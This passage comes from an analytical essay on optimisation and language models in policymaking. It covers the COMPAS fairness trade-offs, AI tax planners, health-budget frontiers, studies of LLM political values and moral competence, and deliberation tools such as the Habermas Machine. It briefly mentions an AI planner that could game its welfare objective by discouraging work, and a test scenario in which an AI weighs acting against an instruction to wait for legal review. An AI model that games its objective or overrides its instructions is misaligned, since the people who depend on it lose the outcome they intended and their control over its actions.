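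The table applies this to two groups of 1,000, with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each.

| | Group with 50% reoffending | Group with 30% reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk | 300 | 180 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 200 | 120 |
| Share of high-risk ratings that prove right | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500, or 40% | 120 of 700, or about 17% |

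A high-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups, but someone who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to receive one in the first group. If a court required a false positive rate of 40% in both groups and the false negative rate stayed the same, the tool would wrongly rate 280 people in the second group as high risk instead of 120. Only 39% of the high-risk ratings in that group would then be correct, and a judge would need to know which group a defendant belonged to in order to interpret a rating.

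In the Broward County data that Chouldechova used, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. She found unequal error rates at every cutoff for "high risk", including the stricter one that some of ProPublica's critics preferred. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that a processing error had inflated the reoffending rates, raising the overall rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, but had barely affected the false positive and false negative rates. The conflict remains as long as the corrected reoffending rates differ between the groups.

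More accurate prediction would shrink the gap between the groups' false positive rates. With a PPV of 0.9 and the same FNR, the rates in the table would be about 7% and 3%, a gap of four percentage points rather than 23. But the gap closes completely only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool makes no mistakes. A tool is unlikely to make no mistakes, because whether someone reoffends depends partly on events that have not happened yet.

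An optimiser cannot determine which kind of fairness to give up. It can find the most accurate tool whose high-risk ratings are equally reliable, or the most accurate tool with equal error rates, and each will be best by its own standard. It could instead minimise a weighted sum of the two kinds of unfairness, but choosing the weights means deciding how much of one kind to accept to reduce the other, which is what the two sides disagree about.

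People can still give reasons for choosing one over the other. Chouldechova's analysis suggests that much depends on what happens to those rated high risk. If they face higher bail or longer sentences, unequal false positive rates mean that people who would not have reoffended suffer more in one group than in the other. If a high rating leads to help, as it is meant to with some tools, a false positive may even benefit the person. Police records also include only the crimes that police detect, so a group under heavier surveillance will appear to reoffend more, and the difference in p may come partly from a bad proxy. For Nyrup and colleagues, the deeper problem with COMPAS was that nobody had made the choice between these standards explicit until journalists audited the tool.

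### The AI Economist and its successors

Some research on tax policy hands more of the design to a machine. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) built a small simulated economy whose members gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for money. Each member is a neural network that learns by trial and error how to get the most income for the least work. Another neural network, the planner, learns to set the tax rates, and the simulation divides the revenue equally among the members.

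Learning at two levels is unstable because the workers and the tax planner each change the other's best strategy as they learn. The researchers therefore trained the workers first without taxes, then with near-random tax rates, and only gradually let the planner optimise. In a simple economy where each worker makes one decision, the planner set almost the same taxes as the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula, which is the theoretical optimum there.

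For the richer economy, the researchers' main objective was equality multiplied by productivity, which is total income. Equality is 1 minus a rescaled Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so it runs from 0 when one person has everything to 1 when everyone has the same. The planner beat the Saez tax on this objective by over 12% with four workers and 8.6% with ten. It did so even though high earners had learned to cut their tax bills by moving income between years, which no rule prohibited.

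Zheng and colleagues chose to maximise the product of equality and income, and they note that a designer may pick any objective. Their choice determines how much income the planner will give up for more equality. An economy with equality of 0.5 and income of 100 scores 50, while one with equality of 0.8 and income of 65 scores 52, so the planner would choose the second even though its income is more than a third lower. The researchers also tested a second objective, the sum of individual wellbeing with more weight on people with low incomes. The Saez tax always beat a version of the US federal schedule on that objective, but often lost to it on the product. With ten workers, the planner's own tax schedules also differed between the two objectives.

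Later work has changed the methods more than the source of the objective. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) still scores its planner on equality multiplied by productivity in the same simulated world. *TaxAgent* (2025) uses a language model to design taxes and also judges the results by equality and productivity.

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced both the workers and the planner with language models. It simulated up to 100 workers, with incomes and personal histories drawn from US census data, and instructed the planner to maximise the sum of each worker's wellbeing divided by that worker's income before tax. The planner's taxes scored 93% higher than current US rates, and a direct search through variations on its tax schedule reached 114%. The language model was small even for 2025, so this shortfall is a poor guide to what current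 models could do. Because the objective divides by income, a worker counts for more after earning less, and a planner could in principle raise its score by discouraging work. This planner does not seem to have done so, since incomes before tax stayed stable in the experiments, but better search would make the problem more worrying.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game*, had several governments compete for capital that could move between them. Compared with a standard learning method, theirs raised average output by 4.1% and cut income inequality by 5%. Each government maximised the logarithm of output multiplied by equality, measured as 1 minus the Gini coefficient. Guo and colleagues say they took the logarithm to keep the numbers in a manageable range, but it also makes equality far more important relative to output,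 by an amount that depends on the units. Without the logarithm, equality has to double to make up for halving output. With it, if output is 1,000,000, halving output lowers the natural logarithm only from 13.8 to 13.1, so a 5% rise in equality is enough. If the same output is recorded in thousands, the required rise is 11%.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that the AI Economist's welfare ranking depends on the choice of welfare function and on people responding only in the ways the simulation allows. Researchers can account for more responses by building richer simulations, as Guo and colleagues did by letting capital leave, but this does not help them choose the welfare function.

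### Constraints

A rule can forbid an unwanted means, but a plan can obey the rule without serving its purpose. The police force could require at least 20 officers to work on fraud, and the optimiser would then find the best plan that meets this requirement. If only successful prosecutions count, those officers will do best by pursuing the easiest frauds, perhaps benefit claims with a wrong address, and leaving the complicated ones alone.

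A study from Thailand gives some idea of what constraints prevent and what is lost by imposing them. In *Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Songserm, Pitakaso and colleagues (2026) built a system to divide a regional health budget between nutrition, mental health, risky behaviour and accident prevention. The region has 4.6 million people, and the system tested its plans on a simulated population of 460,000. It measured health in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which count years lost to early death and illness. Several safeguards constrained the system. It could change its approach only gradually, each plan had to beat existing policy even under pessimistic assumptions, and public health experts could reject or modify any plan.

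Without these safeguards, the system prevented 2.3% more ill health in the simulation, but it also produced 47 plans that expert reviewers flagged as harmful, politically infeasible or ethically problematic. Some concentrated resources too heavily, and others overestimated how far people would comply. Only the experts caught the plans that were politically infeasible or needed infrastructure that did not exist, because the simulation could not reveal those faults. The safeguards therefore reduced the simulated health benefit only slightly, but part of the protection came from people who recognised problems that nobody had written down as rules.

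### Showing the whole frontier

When two aims conflict, an analyst can avoid combining them into one score. A computer can instead find every option that no other option beats on one aim without doing worse on the other. Economists call these options Pareto-efficient, and together they form a trade-off frontier. Someone who cares only about the chosen measures has no reason to pick an option off the frontier.

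Songserm and colleagues found 127 such plans for the Thai region, which differed in total health gained, health gained per baht, and how evenly the gains were spread across income groups. The most equal plan prevented 16.3% less ill health than plans aimed at people at high risk. Officials can discuss whether greater equality is worth that loss without first agreeing on a formula. But anyone shown only the AI Economist's best tax schedule would have to accept the trade-off between equality and productivity set by multiplying the two.

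Songserm and colleagues say their method offers no principled way to choose among the 127 plans on the frontier, and they think this is right because the choice calls for democratic deliberation. They also worry that busy officials will take the plan that prevents the most ill health. Yet they recommend one compromise plan themselves, and an official facing 127 options may well adopt whichever one the analysts highlight.

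The frontier also depends on value judgements, since someone has to choose what it measures. The Thai system gives no special priority to children or to the most severe illnesses, as its designers acknowledge. It also counts a plan as most equal when every income group gains the same amount of health. If poorer people start out sicker, equal gains preserve the existing gap, and a plan that helped the poorest most would count as less equal. Someone who wanted to close the gap might therefore not find their preferred plan among the 127.

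### Systems that ask

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has argued for another approach, in which machines remain uncertain about what people want and learn it from their choices and answers. Such a system assigns a probability to each of several possible objectives and asks people a question when the answer could change what it should do.

In the policing example, closing the fraud squad would add 60 prosecutions. The system might assign an 80% probability to the police chief caring only about the total, and 20% to the chief finding the closure so objectionable that the net effect would be as bad as losing 400 prosecutions. Closing the squad without asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 400 = −32, compared with 0 for leaving it open. Asking first, and closing it only if the chief agrees, has an expected value of 0.8 × 60 = 48, minus the effort of asking. If the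 system assigned a 100% probability to the chief caring only about the total, asking would add no expected value, and the system would close the squad without doing so.

This handles forgotten prohibitions better than a fixed list of rules does, because the system has a reason to check before doing something drastic. But it checks only about objections to which it assigns some probability. If its designers never imagined that anyone would mind losing the fraud squad, it could close the squad without checking, just as an ordinary optimiser would. Language models could help, since they have learned from many human complaints and might well list the neglect of fraud among the objections to the plan. The approach also assumes that somebody can answer the system's questions. The chief may not know how many extra street-crime prosecutions would justify closing the squad, and the chief's answer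 may differ from the one fraud victims or the city's voters would give.

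## What language models do when asked which outcome is better

The AI Economist could rank tax schedules only after its designers had programmed it to multiply equality by income. When asked whether a town should accept a halfway house, or whether a country should spend more on pensions, a language model gives an answer with reasons, even though nobody has written its standard as a formula. Philosophers disagree about whether such answers are judgements, but researchers can still measure which outcomes models choose and how easily those choices change.

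### Where the answers come from

Developers train a language model in stages. It first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. That text contains arguments for generous pensions and arguments against them, so a model at this stage can continue either. Developers then train it to answer questions, largely with the help of human ratings. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to give each answer a score, r, that fits their choices. Developers commonly assume that people prefer answer A to answer B with this probability:

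P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Equal scores mean that a rater is equally likely to prefer either answer, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring one. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. Training therefore has an objective, but it is a proxy because it rewards answers that raters like. For example, a rater who likes an answer about pensions has not seen how the policy would affect pensioners.

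Some developers also use written principles. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, the model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of such principles.

These later stages of training seem to matter a good deal for political questions. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, 2026) cites tests in which David Rozado gave eleven political questionnaires to 24 conversational systems. Systems that had been through the later stages leaned left, while models without them did not answer consistently. The direction of the change can also differ between models. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after later training, and found that it moved the values expressed by Alibaba's Qwen models almost directly towards the human average, but moved those of Meta's early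 Llama models in a considerably different direction.

### Four models divide a social budget

In April 2026, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán asked four models to divide a national social budget. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and xAI's Grok-4. All four now have more capable successors, and GPT-4o was nearly two years old at the time.

Each model received the instruction "You are a public policy expert", a total budget, a short description of a country's problems, and twelve areas of spending divided into 72 sub-categories. Spain's budget was $390bn, and its problems included youth unemployment of about 28%, a housing crisis and rapid ageing. Germany's was $1.2tn, and its problems included ageing, the integration of more than two million refugees, the energy transition and housing shortages in large cities. The models had to allocate the budget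 in percentages that added up to 100 and justify each one in a sentence or two. Six runs of each model for each country produced 48 budgets.

On average, the models gave pensions and older people 15.3% of the budget in Spain and 14.1% in Germany. The researchers' reference figure, built from OECD and Eurostat statistics on European social spending, was 40–45%. The table compares the areas for which they had a reference figure. Its last column shows what each area would have received if a model had split the budget equally among the 72 sub-categories.

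| Area | European reference | Models' average | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 40–45% | 15.3% | 6.9% |
| Health | 25–30% | 18.6% | 15.3% |
| Children and family | 8–10% | 5.9% | 8.3% |
| Employment | 5–6% | 11.2% | 9.7% |
| Housing | 1–3% | 8.7% | 9.7% |

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán conclude that the models are systematically biased. They think the models reflect public debate, where housing and youth unemployment are prominent, rather than actual government spending. They may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table.

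The models' shares are not directly comparable with the reference because the models divided a wider budget, whose twelve areas included education, justice, the environment and migration. The five areas in the table received only about 60% of the models' budgets. If we count only those five and use the midpoint of each reference range, health gets 31% from the models and 32% in the reference, and families get about 10% in both. Pensions still get much less from the models, at 26% against 49% in the reference, but that is about half the reference share instead of a third.

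The list of sub-categories may also have influenced the answers. It had seven entries for housing and five for pensions, and the models gave housing slightly less than an even split across the entries would have. GPT-4o gave pensions about 8% in both countries, also close to an even split. The prompts mentioned housing problems in both countries, so the emphasis on housing may not have come from public debate. Varying the list and the description in the prompts would help separate these explanations.

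The larger problem is treating existing budgets as the right answer. European governments spend heavily on pensions because of commitments they made over decades. If any departure from current spending were an error, no reform could be an improvement. A 22-year-old Spaniard who can't find a job or a flat might prefer the models' budget, and the OECD average would not show that she was wrong.

A better objection to the models' budget is that it would cut Spain's pension spending to $60bn, from about $166bn at the midpoint of the reference range. Many retired people could not replace the lost income, and they had planned their lives around the pensions the state promised them. This objection is based on need and on promises, so it would still apply if every other country in Europe had already made the same cut.

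The differences between models are harder to dismiss. Claude gave Spanish pensions 25.6% of the budget and GPT-4o gave them 7.9%, a difference of $69bn in recommended spending. DeepSeek's share for health in Spain ranged from 7% to 24% across six identical requests. Only Claude changed its priorities much between countries, putting pensions first in Spain and health first in Germany. Where a model was developed did not predict its budget, since Claude's and DeepSeek's budgets were the most alike, with a correlation of 0.99 in Spain.

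The study's significance tests add little to this. With 24 budgets per country, the test statistic cannot exceed 23, yet the study reports 49.5 for spending on justice. It seems to have counted the sub-categories within each budget as separate observations. These are not independent, because they come from the same run and share the same money, so the p-values probably make the differences look more certain than they are.

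### Whose values the answers resemble

Surveys allow a broader comparison because thousands of people have answered the same questions. Zhang and colleagues put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs. They placed the models and the people on ten dimensions from the work of psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including security, tradition, achievement and benevolence, and sorted the people into five profiles. Most leading models came closest to a profile high in stimulation, power and self-direction, which described only 10.5% of the people.

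Even that profile was not a close match. Most models were further from every country than the two least similar countries were from each other. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was about two and a half times as far from the human average as Claude Opus 4.6. About half of the 21 models that the researchers examined most closely gave less varied answers than the population of any country, so asking one model many times is a poor substitute for polling many people.

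Zhang and colleagues go further and conclude that models have an internal value system, which they compare to a crystal. Part of their case is that two models asked to predict the emoji in a tweet often repeated the same wrong answer. Being consistently wrong on a task with correct answers is rather different from having values. Their measurements of how context changes answers are more useful. Prompts about social norms significantly shifted eight of the ten dimensions. Having a model reason before answering made it 10–14% less responsive to economic circumstances, norms and hierarchy, but 13% more responsive to risk. An official who switches on a model's reasoning mode may therefore also change how much risk affects its answers.

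The length of the answer can matter too. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, had five families of small open models choose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas, and inferred from the choices which of 301 values each model ranked highest. They then asked for 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma in order of importance, and inferred the values again from that order. The rankings from choices were only weakly correlated with those from arguments. The difference in method could partly explain this. But even among the lists of arguments, the rankings from five matched those from 10 or 20 less well than the rankings from 10 and 20 matched each other. Answers were less consistent on public issues such as crime and automation than on everyday dilemmas, which is discouraging for policy analysis. The models were far smaller than those a government would probably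 use today.

Models' political leanings look steadier. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through twenty role-plays on subjects such as unions, surveillance and carbon taxes. Each role-play had four stages: a conflict, competing loyalties, a deadline, and a question about what the model had sacrificed. Three models, including Grok and Claude, which were also being tested, scored the answers on ten traits. These scores were combined into a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Seven of the eight models leaned left, and Grok's slight lean to the right was not statistically significant. No model moved more than 8.5 points between the first stage and the last.

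It is less clear how far left the seven models lean. When Khetan and Khetan tested the judges on a deliberately balanced answer, the judges scored it 15.5 to the left, and one of the paper's tables puts Claude at only 24.8. The scale also counts "nuanced pragmatism" as a left-wing trait and "moral certainty" as a right-wing one, so a cautious answer that weighs both sides scores as left-wing whatever it concludes. The tables also give different scores for the same models, so the direction of the lean is more reliable than its size. We also can't tell from the overall score what a model will recommend. GPT supported raising the minimum wage to $25, while Claude and Grok opposed it.

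A more abstract approach is to look for the objective that a model's choices imply. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) treat a model as if it were maximising a utility function, U, and count how often its preferences form cycles. If a model prefers a new clinic to a new school, the school to a new road, and the road to the clinic, then U(clinic) > U(school) > U(road) > U(clinic), which is impossible. A model with many such cycles has no single ranking of outcomes. Consistent preferences can still be terrible, since a model that always preferred the option that killed the most people would have no cycles.

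### Acceptable answers and moral competence

Haas and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2026, distinguish moral performance, producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, producing them for morally appropriate reasons. A model could perform well by imitating what people say about ethics. This might not matter in familiar cases, but it would give us little reason to trust the model in an unfamiliar one. The University of Alabama at Birmingham's account of the paper gives the example of deciding who receives an organ transplant. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar similarly object in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing tests mostly check whether a model's answers match those of humans.

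*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested moral competence by asking six models and some members of the public to identify the morally relevant features of twelve published dilemmas, weigh them and reach a conclusion. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs. The models did as well as the human respondents or better on every measure. GPT-4o had the largest lead at identifying relevant features, equivalent to winning about 58% of its comparisons with human answers.

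The researchers wrote twelve new cases, removed the morally loaded words and mixed the important facts with irrelevant ones. This time three of the six models did worse than the public at identifying relevant features, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet winning only about 41% of comparisons. Published dilemmas may be easier because models have seen them in training and because their writers have already left out the irrelevant facts, which policy questions usually include.

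More recent models seem to handle noise better. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, had eight models list the relevant features of 1,000 cases, with and without distractions such as an emotional story or an unrelated conversation. The average similarity in meaning between the two lists was 0.80 to 0.86 for every model, compared with about 0.61 for lists from unrelated cases. A much weaker model scored close to 0.61 in several conditions, so the measure can detect failure. But the researchers point out that a model that gave the same vague list for each version of a case would also pass.

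Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, compared models with professional philosophers. The philosophers had listed what a good analysis of each moral dilemma should cover, and earlier researchers had marked models' essays against those lists, with disappointing results. Zhu and Lazar instead asked the models to write their own lists. In a sample of 100 dilemmas, the lists from three leading models covered 84–89% of what the philosophers had included, whereas the same models' essays scored only 68–72%. The models also raised many considerations the philosophers had left out.

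This is good evidence that leading models know which considerations are relevant. But a model with only three billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone, covered 81% of the philosophers' points, while its essays scored 54%. Listing considerations is apparently much easier than using them well. Officials have the same difficulty, since two ministers can agree on every advantage and drawback of a bypass and still disagree about whether to build it.

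*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested decisions instead of lists. The researchers gave nine models three scenarios in which an AI system had to act or hold back. In one, a system monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for legal review. In another, a customer-service system must decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already said she is worried about money. The researchers wrote each scenario in five wordings and at five levels of seriousness, and ran each combination 100 times.

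The tests checked whether a model's choices stayed the same when only the wording changed, moved in one direction as the stakes rose, and differed from a coin toss. They also checked whether the model took an option that everyone involved preferred and the rules allowed, but they did not define which choice was right. Wording alone changed how often a model chose to act by as much as 99 percentage points, and by more than 50 points for eight of the nine models in at least one scenario. Doing well in one scenario did not predict doing well in another. Llama 3.3, for example, scored a perfect 1.00 in the leak scenario but 0.36 in one about a financial firm's use of data.

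Libert and colleagues go too far when they suggest from this that such systems are not yet the kind of thing that can be aligned with human values. When answers were averaged over the five wordings, most models responded to the stakes in a consistent direction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96% of the time when it was cheap and 2% of the time when it cost half the customer's monthly pension. The researchers also chose dilemmas with two defensible answers, where people's choices might depend on wording too, and they did not test any people for comparison.

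An official who asks a model once for a verdict on a policy may get an answer that a paraphrase of the question would reverse. Asking in twenty wordings would reveal this with little effort. If the answers split evenly, the model does not consistently favour either outcome, and the official should not report whichever answer came first.

### How people rate the advice

Another way to assess models is to ask people to rate their moral advice. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations by humans and GPT-4 without knowing which was which. Later studies compared models with experts. Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that a model could rival an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*,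 published in March 2026, includes a pilot comparing GPT-4 with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on twenty dilemmas from his newspaper column, "The Ethicist".

People rate a justification differently depending on whether they think a human or a model wrote it. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants often could not tell human justifications from a model's. They tended to prefer the model's in complex cases, but agreed more with justifications they believed a human had written. The public may therefore oppose machine advice partly because it comes from a machine, and better advice would not remove that objection.

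High ratings are also weaker evidence of competence than they seem. Developers train models to produce answers that human raters like, so we should expect human raters to like them. In Kilov and colleagues' second experiment in 2025, a further 586 people rated professional philosophers' answers no higher than those of the public. Philosophers may be no better than the public at everyday dilemmas, or most people may be unable to recognise when they are. In the second case, a model rated as highly as an ethicist may have matched only the ethicist's style.

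People can also prefer a model's advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of any winnings to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with a language model and others with a person who was not an ethicist. They preferred the model's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. The test was narrow, covering only one small donation, and a biased model can shift its users' choices in other settings.

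### Wrong forecasts and different values

When a model recommends a bad policy, the recommendation alone does not show whether the model has the wrong values or has the right values but wrongly predicts what the policy would do.

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) measured forecasting errors separately. It asked four models what each of 40 policies had done, using policies whose effects economists and social scientists had already estimated. With five prompt styles and ten repetitions, the experiment had 8,000 trials. Some of the policies had surprising effects. In one well-known study, lateness increased when nurseries began to fine parents for collecting their children late, apparently because parents came to see the fine as a price.

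The models were right 79.6% of the time overall, but only 69.3% on questions about whether something had increased, decreased or stayed the same. On those harder questions, they did about as well on surprising results as on obvious ones. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 27 percentage points on obvious results but by only 14 on surprising ones. On the nursery fines, the models were right just 39% of the time. Taking the majority answer from ten attempts barely improved overall accuracy, so most of the errors recurred across attempts.

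The differences between models were larger. On the surprising results where the model had to give a direction, GPT-4.1 scored 43% and GPT-5.2 scored 94.5%. Forecasting errors of this kind may be disappearing as models improve. However, all 40 findings were prominent enough that they probably appeared in the training text, and a new policy has no published results for a model to learn from.

The prompts also affected accuracy. Telling a model that it was an experienced econometrician lowered its overall accuracy from 81% to 69%, partly because it answered "no significant change" too often. Claiming that analysts agreed the policy had no effect lowered accuracy to 57%. If a ministry includes its own provisional view in the question, the model may therefore repeat that view and give reasons for it.

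To find out whether a disagreement is about facts or values, an analyst can give the model the facts and ask again. Suppose a model recommends fining parents who pick up their children late. If it withdraws the recommendation when told that fines would increase lateness, its forecast was wrong. If it still recommends fines, perhaps because they would pay staff for the extra hours, the disagreement is about goals. The budget experiment lacked this step. The prompt gave the models a total and a list of problems, but not what each country already owed its pensioners. If a model raised its pension share from 8% after seeing those commitments, the original figure would have been due to missing information; if it kept the share at 8%, the figure would reflect a priority that people could debate.

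### Scoring the evidence for a policy

Even a task that looks purely factual can involve this mixture. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, built a tool called Policy Atlas to help officials find out which policies have worked elsewhere. Nesta's *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* explains that the tool's developers first had a language model rate the strength of each document's evidence out of five stars, following written criteria. The ratings were inconsistent, and users could not tell how the model had arrived at them.

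The developers therefore limited the model to classifying the kind of study a document reports, and fixed rules turn that classification into a score. Systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies, score highest and expert opinion scores lowest, with a penalty for causal studies that have small samples. The model also explains its classification, so a user can disagree with it. The best model, GPT-5.2, chose the right category for 76.7% of 90 documents that people had already labelled.

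These mistakes are at least easy to check, because a document either is a systematic review or isn't. The harder choices are now in the rules, and Nesta acknowledges that its ranking reflects a particular view of what counts as good evidence. In social care, for example, officials may want to know how a service felt to the people who used it, and they could learn more from a few interviews than from a large trial. The star ratings presumably involved similar choices, but users could not see them. With written rules, a social care team can see that interviews rank low and decide to read them anyway.

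## Learning values from the public

Nesta's rules are based on its developers' values. A machine could instead learn the public's values and apply them. It would then only have to score and predict, without making its own judgements. Researchers have tried four main ways of doing this.

| Method | What it takes in | What it gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness-to-pay survey | Sums of money that people say they would pay | A price for an effect |
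| Learning from votes | Votes between rules that people have tried | A rule that wins votes |
| Drafting group statements | Written opinions, then criticisms of a draft | A statement the group is likely to endorse |
| Predicting votes | A person's characteristics and past answers | That person's likely answers to new questions |

### What people would pay

A willingness-to-pay survey describes a change, such as protecting a wetland, and a way of paying for it, such as a rise in council tax. It then asks respondents whether they would pay a particular sum. The sum varies between respondents, so analysts can estimate how many households would pay each amount. In another version, people choose between packages that differ in several features and in cost. If they will pay an extra £10 a year for five more hectares of wetland, each hectare is worth about £2 a year to them.

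Suppose a scheme can go ahead only if a wetland is worth at least £8m, and 400,000 households live nearby. If a survey finds that 30% of them would pay £100 each and the rest nothing, the total is £12m and the scheme passes. But if the council held a vote on raising the £8m through a levy of £20 per household, the 70% who would pay nothing would vote against it. The survey result depends on both how much people care and how much they can afford. The vote counts everyone equally, however strongly they feel. Someone has to decide whether the council should follow the survey or the vote.

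### A rule that players voted for

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) used votes to train a system to share out money in an online game. Groups of four played for real earnings. In each of ten rounds, one player received 10 coins and the other three received an equal or smaller number. Each player chose how many coins to put into a common fund and kept the rest. The game multiplied the fund by 1.6, and a rule divided it among the players.

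The researchers compared their system with three traditional rules. The table shows what each rule would pay if the richer player put in 5 of 10 coins and the three poorer players each put in both their coins, making a fund of 17.6.

| Rule | Shares depend on | Richer player receives | Each poorer player receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Nothing; all shares are equal | 4.4 | 4.4 |
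| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Equal sharing rewards people who contribute nothing, and contributions fell over time under that rule. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richer player in the table gets back only half of what she put in. Poorer players learned to contribute more, but richer ones did not.

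To find a more popular rule, the researchers recorded people playing and trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted. They then trained another network to set a sharing rule that would win more of these simulated players' votes. New groups of people played under the resulting rule and a rival, and voted on which to play again. The researchers used data from these games to improve the simulated players, and repeated the process.

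In tests with 2,508 people, the learned rule won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian one and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian one. When the starting coins were most unequal, it got 47.4% against the liberal egalitarian rule, which was not reliably different from a tie. The learned rule paid people according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half.

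Koster and colleagues also trained 61 former players for about an hour to divide the fund themselves, and paid them £2 for each vote they won. Of 244 new players, 63.3% preferred the machine's rule to the trained players' decisions. The realism of the simulated players mattered too. When the researchers replaced them with players who only maximised their own earnings, the system learned to give most of the fund to the three poorer players. In games with real people, the richer players then stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, and 57.2% of voters preferred the original version.

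Koster and colleagues say their approach relieves researchers of choosing the objective. Unlike the AI Economist's designers, they did not have to decide how much equality is worth, but they still decided that the best rule is the one with the most votes. The players had also tried both rules with their own money at stake before voting, which people voting on a tax reform can rarely do.

### The Habermas Machine

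Another DeepMind system, the Habermas Machine, drafts statements for groups that disagree, whereas a vote only shows which existing option people prefer. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that political decisions should follow from a free exchange of reasons. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in the UK.

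Members of a small group each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model writes many statements that might express common ground. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the statements. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were ballots. Participants then rank the leading statements themselves and criticise the winner, and the system uses their criticisms to write new versions. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

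*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. Participants also rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased, and the groups were less divided afterwards. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay by the system's developers, reports that the first drafts weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, and that the drafts revised after the criticisms gave minorities more than their proportional weight. The essay attributes the statements' popularity more to the simulated election than to the writing.

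The developers trained the system to maximise group approval, a proxy for a good agreement. But a vague statement can win approval by leaving out whatever people disagree about. Some critics also object to aiming for agreement at all. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's argument that Habermas never said discussion should be designed to produce consensus.

A successor, *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for absent users. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes on their views, and then joins discussions, writes opinions and ranks statements for them. The researchers compared ten ways of producing a group statement. The site's own method represented the agents' opinions best, but its statements were vague. Telling a single model to be specific produced the most practical statements.

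Low and colleagues conclude that agents did not recognise these specific statements as theirs, but the evidence is mixed. Two language models compared each statement with one from a plain prompt. One picked the specific statement in only 26% of comparisons, while the other picked it in 87%, close to its 93% rate for the site's own method. The conflict between being specific and being representative may therefore depend a good deal on the judge.

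The agents' opinions were also suspiciously alike. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote unprompted began with the same phrase. Opinions varied more when the agent first interviewed its user about the topic, though only 33 opinions came from such interviews. When an agent has only general notes on its user, parts of its opinion may come from the language model instead of the user.

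### Simulated citizens

Predicting answers from a profile takes even less of people's time. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, used data from a website where 267 Brazilians chose between pairs of policies during the 2022 presidential election. The 67 policies came from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. He and his colleagues trained six language models on half of the participants and had them predict the other half's choices from characteristics such as age, education and political views.

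The best model was correct 77% of the time, and the models were mostly more accurate than simply assuming that people on the left choose Lula's policies and people on the right choose Bolsonaro's. The models were less accurate for conservatives and for people without a degree, but they were more useful for estimating the whole group's opinion. The answers of a random 5% of participants, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were. Adding one model's predictions for a fifth of the remaining participants raised this to about 75%.

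*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) found that giving a model much more information about a person barely improved the accuracy of its predictions. The model predicted each person's new answers on 164 measures. When it had that person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions, its predictions scored 74.8%, where 100% is a perfect match. When it had only 14 facts, such as age and income, they scored 74.6%. Random answers scored 62.9%. The model's estimate of the average answer was typically about as far off as an estimate from a survey of ten people.

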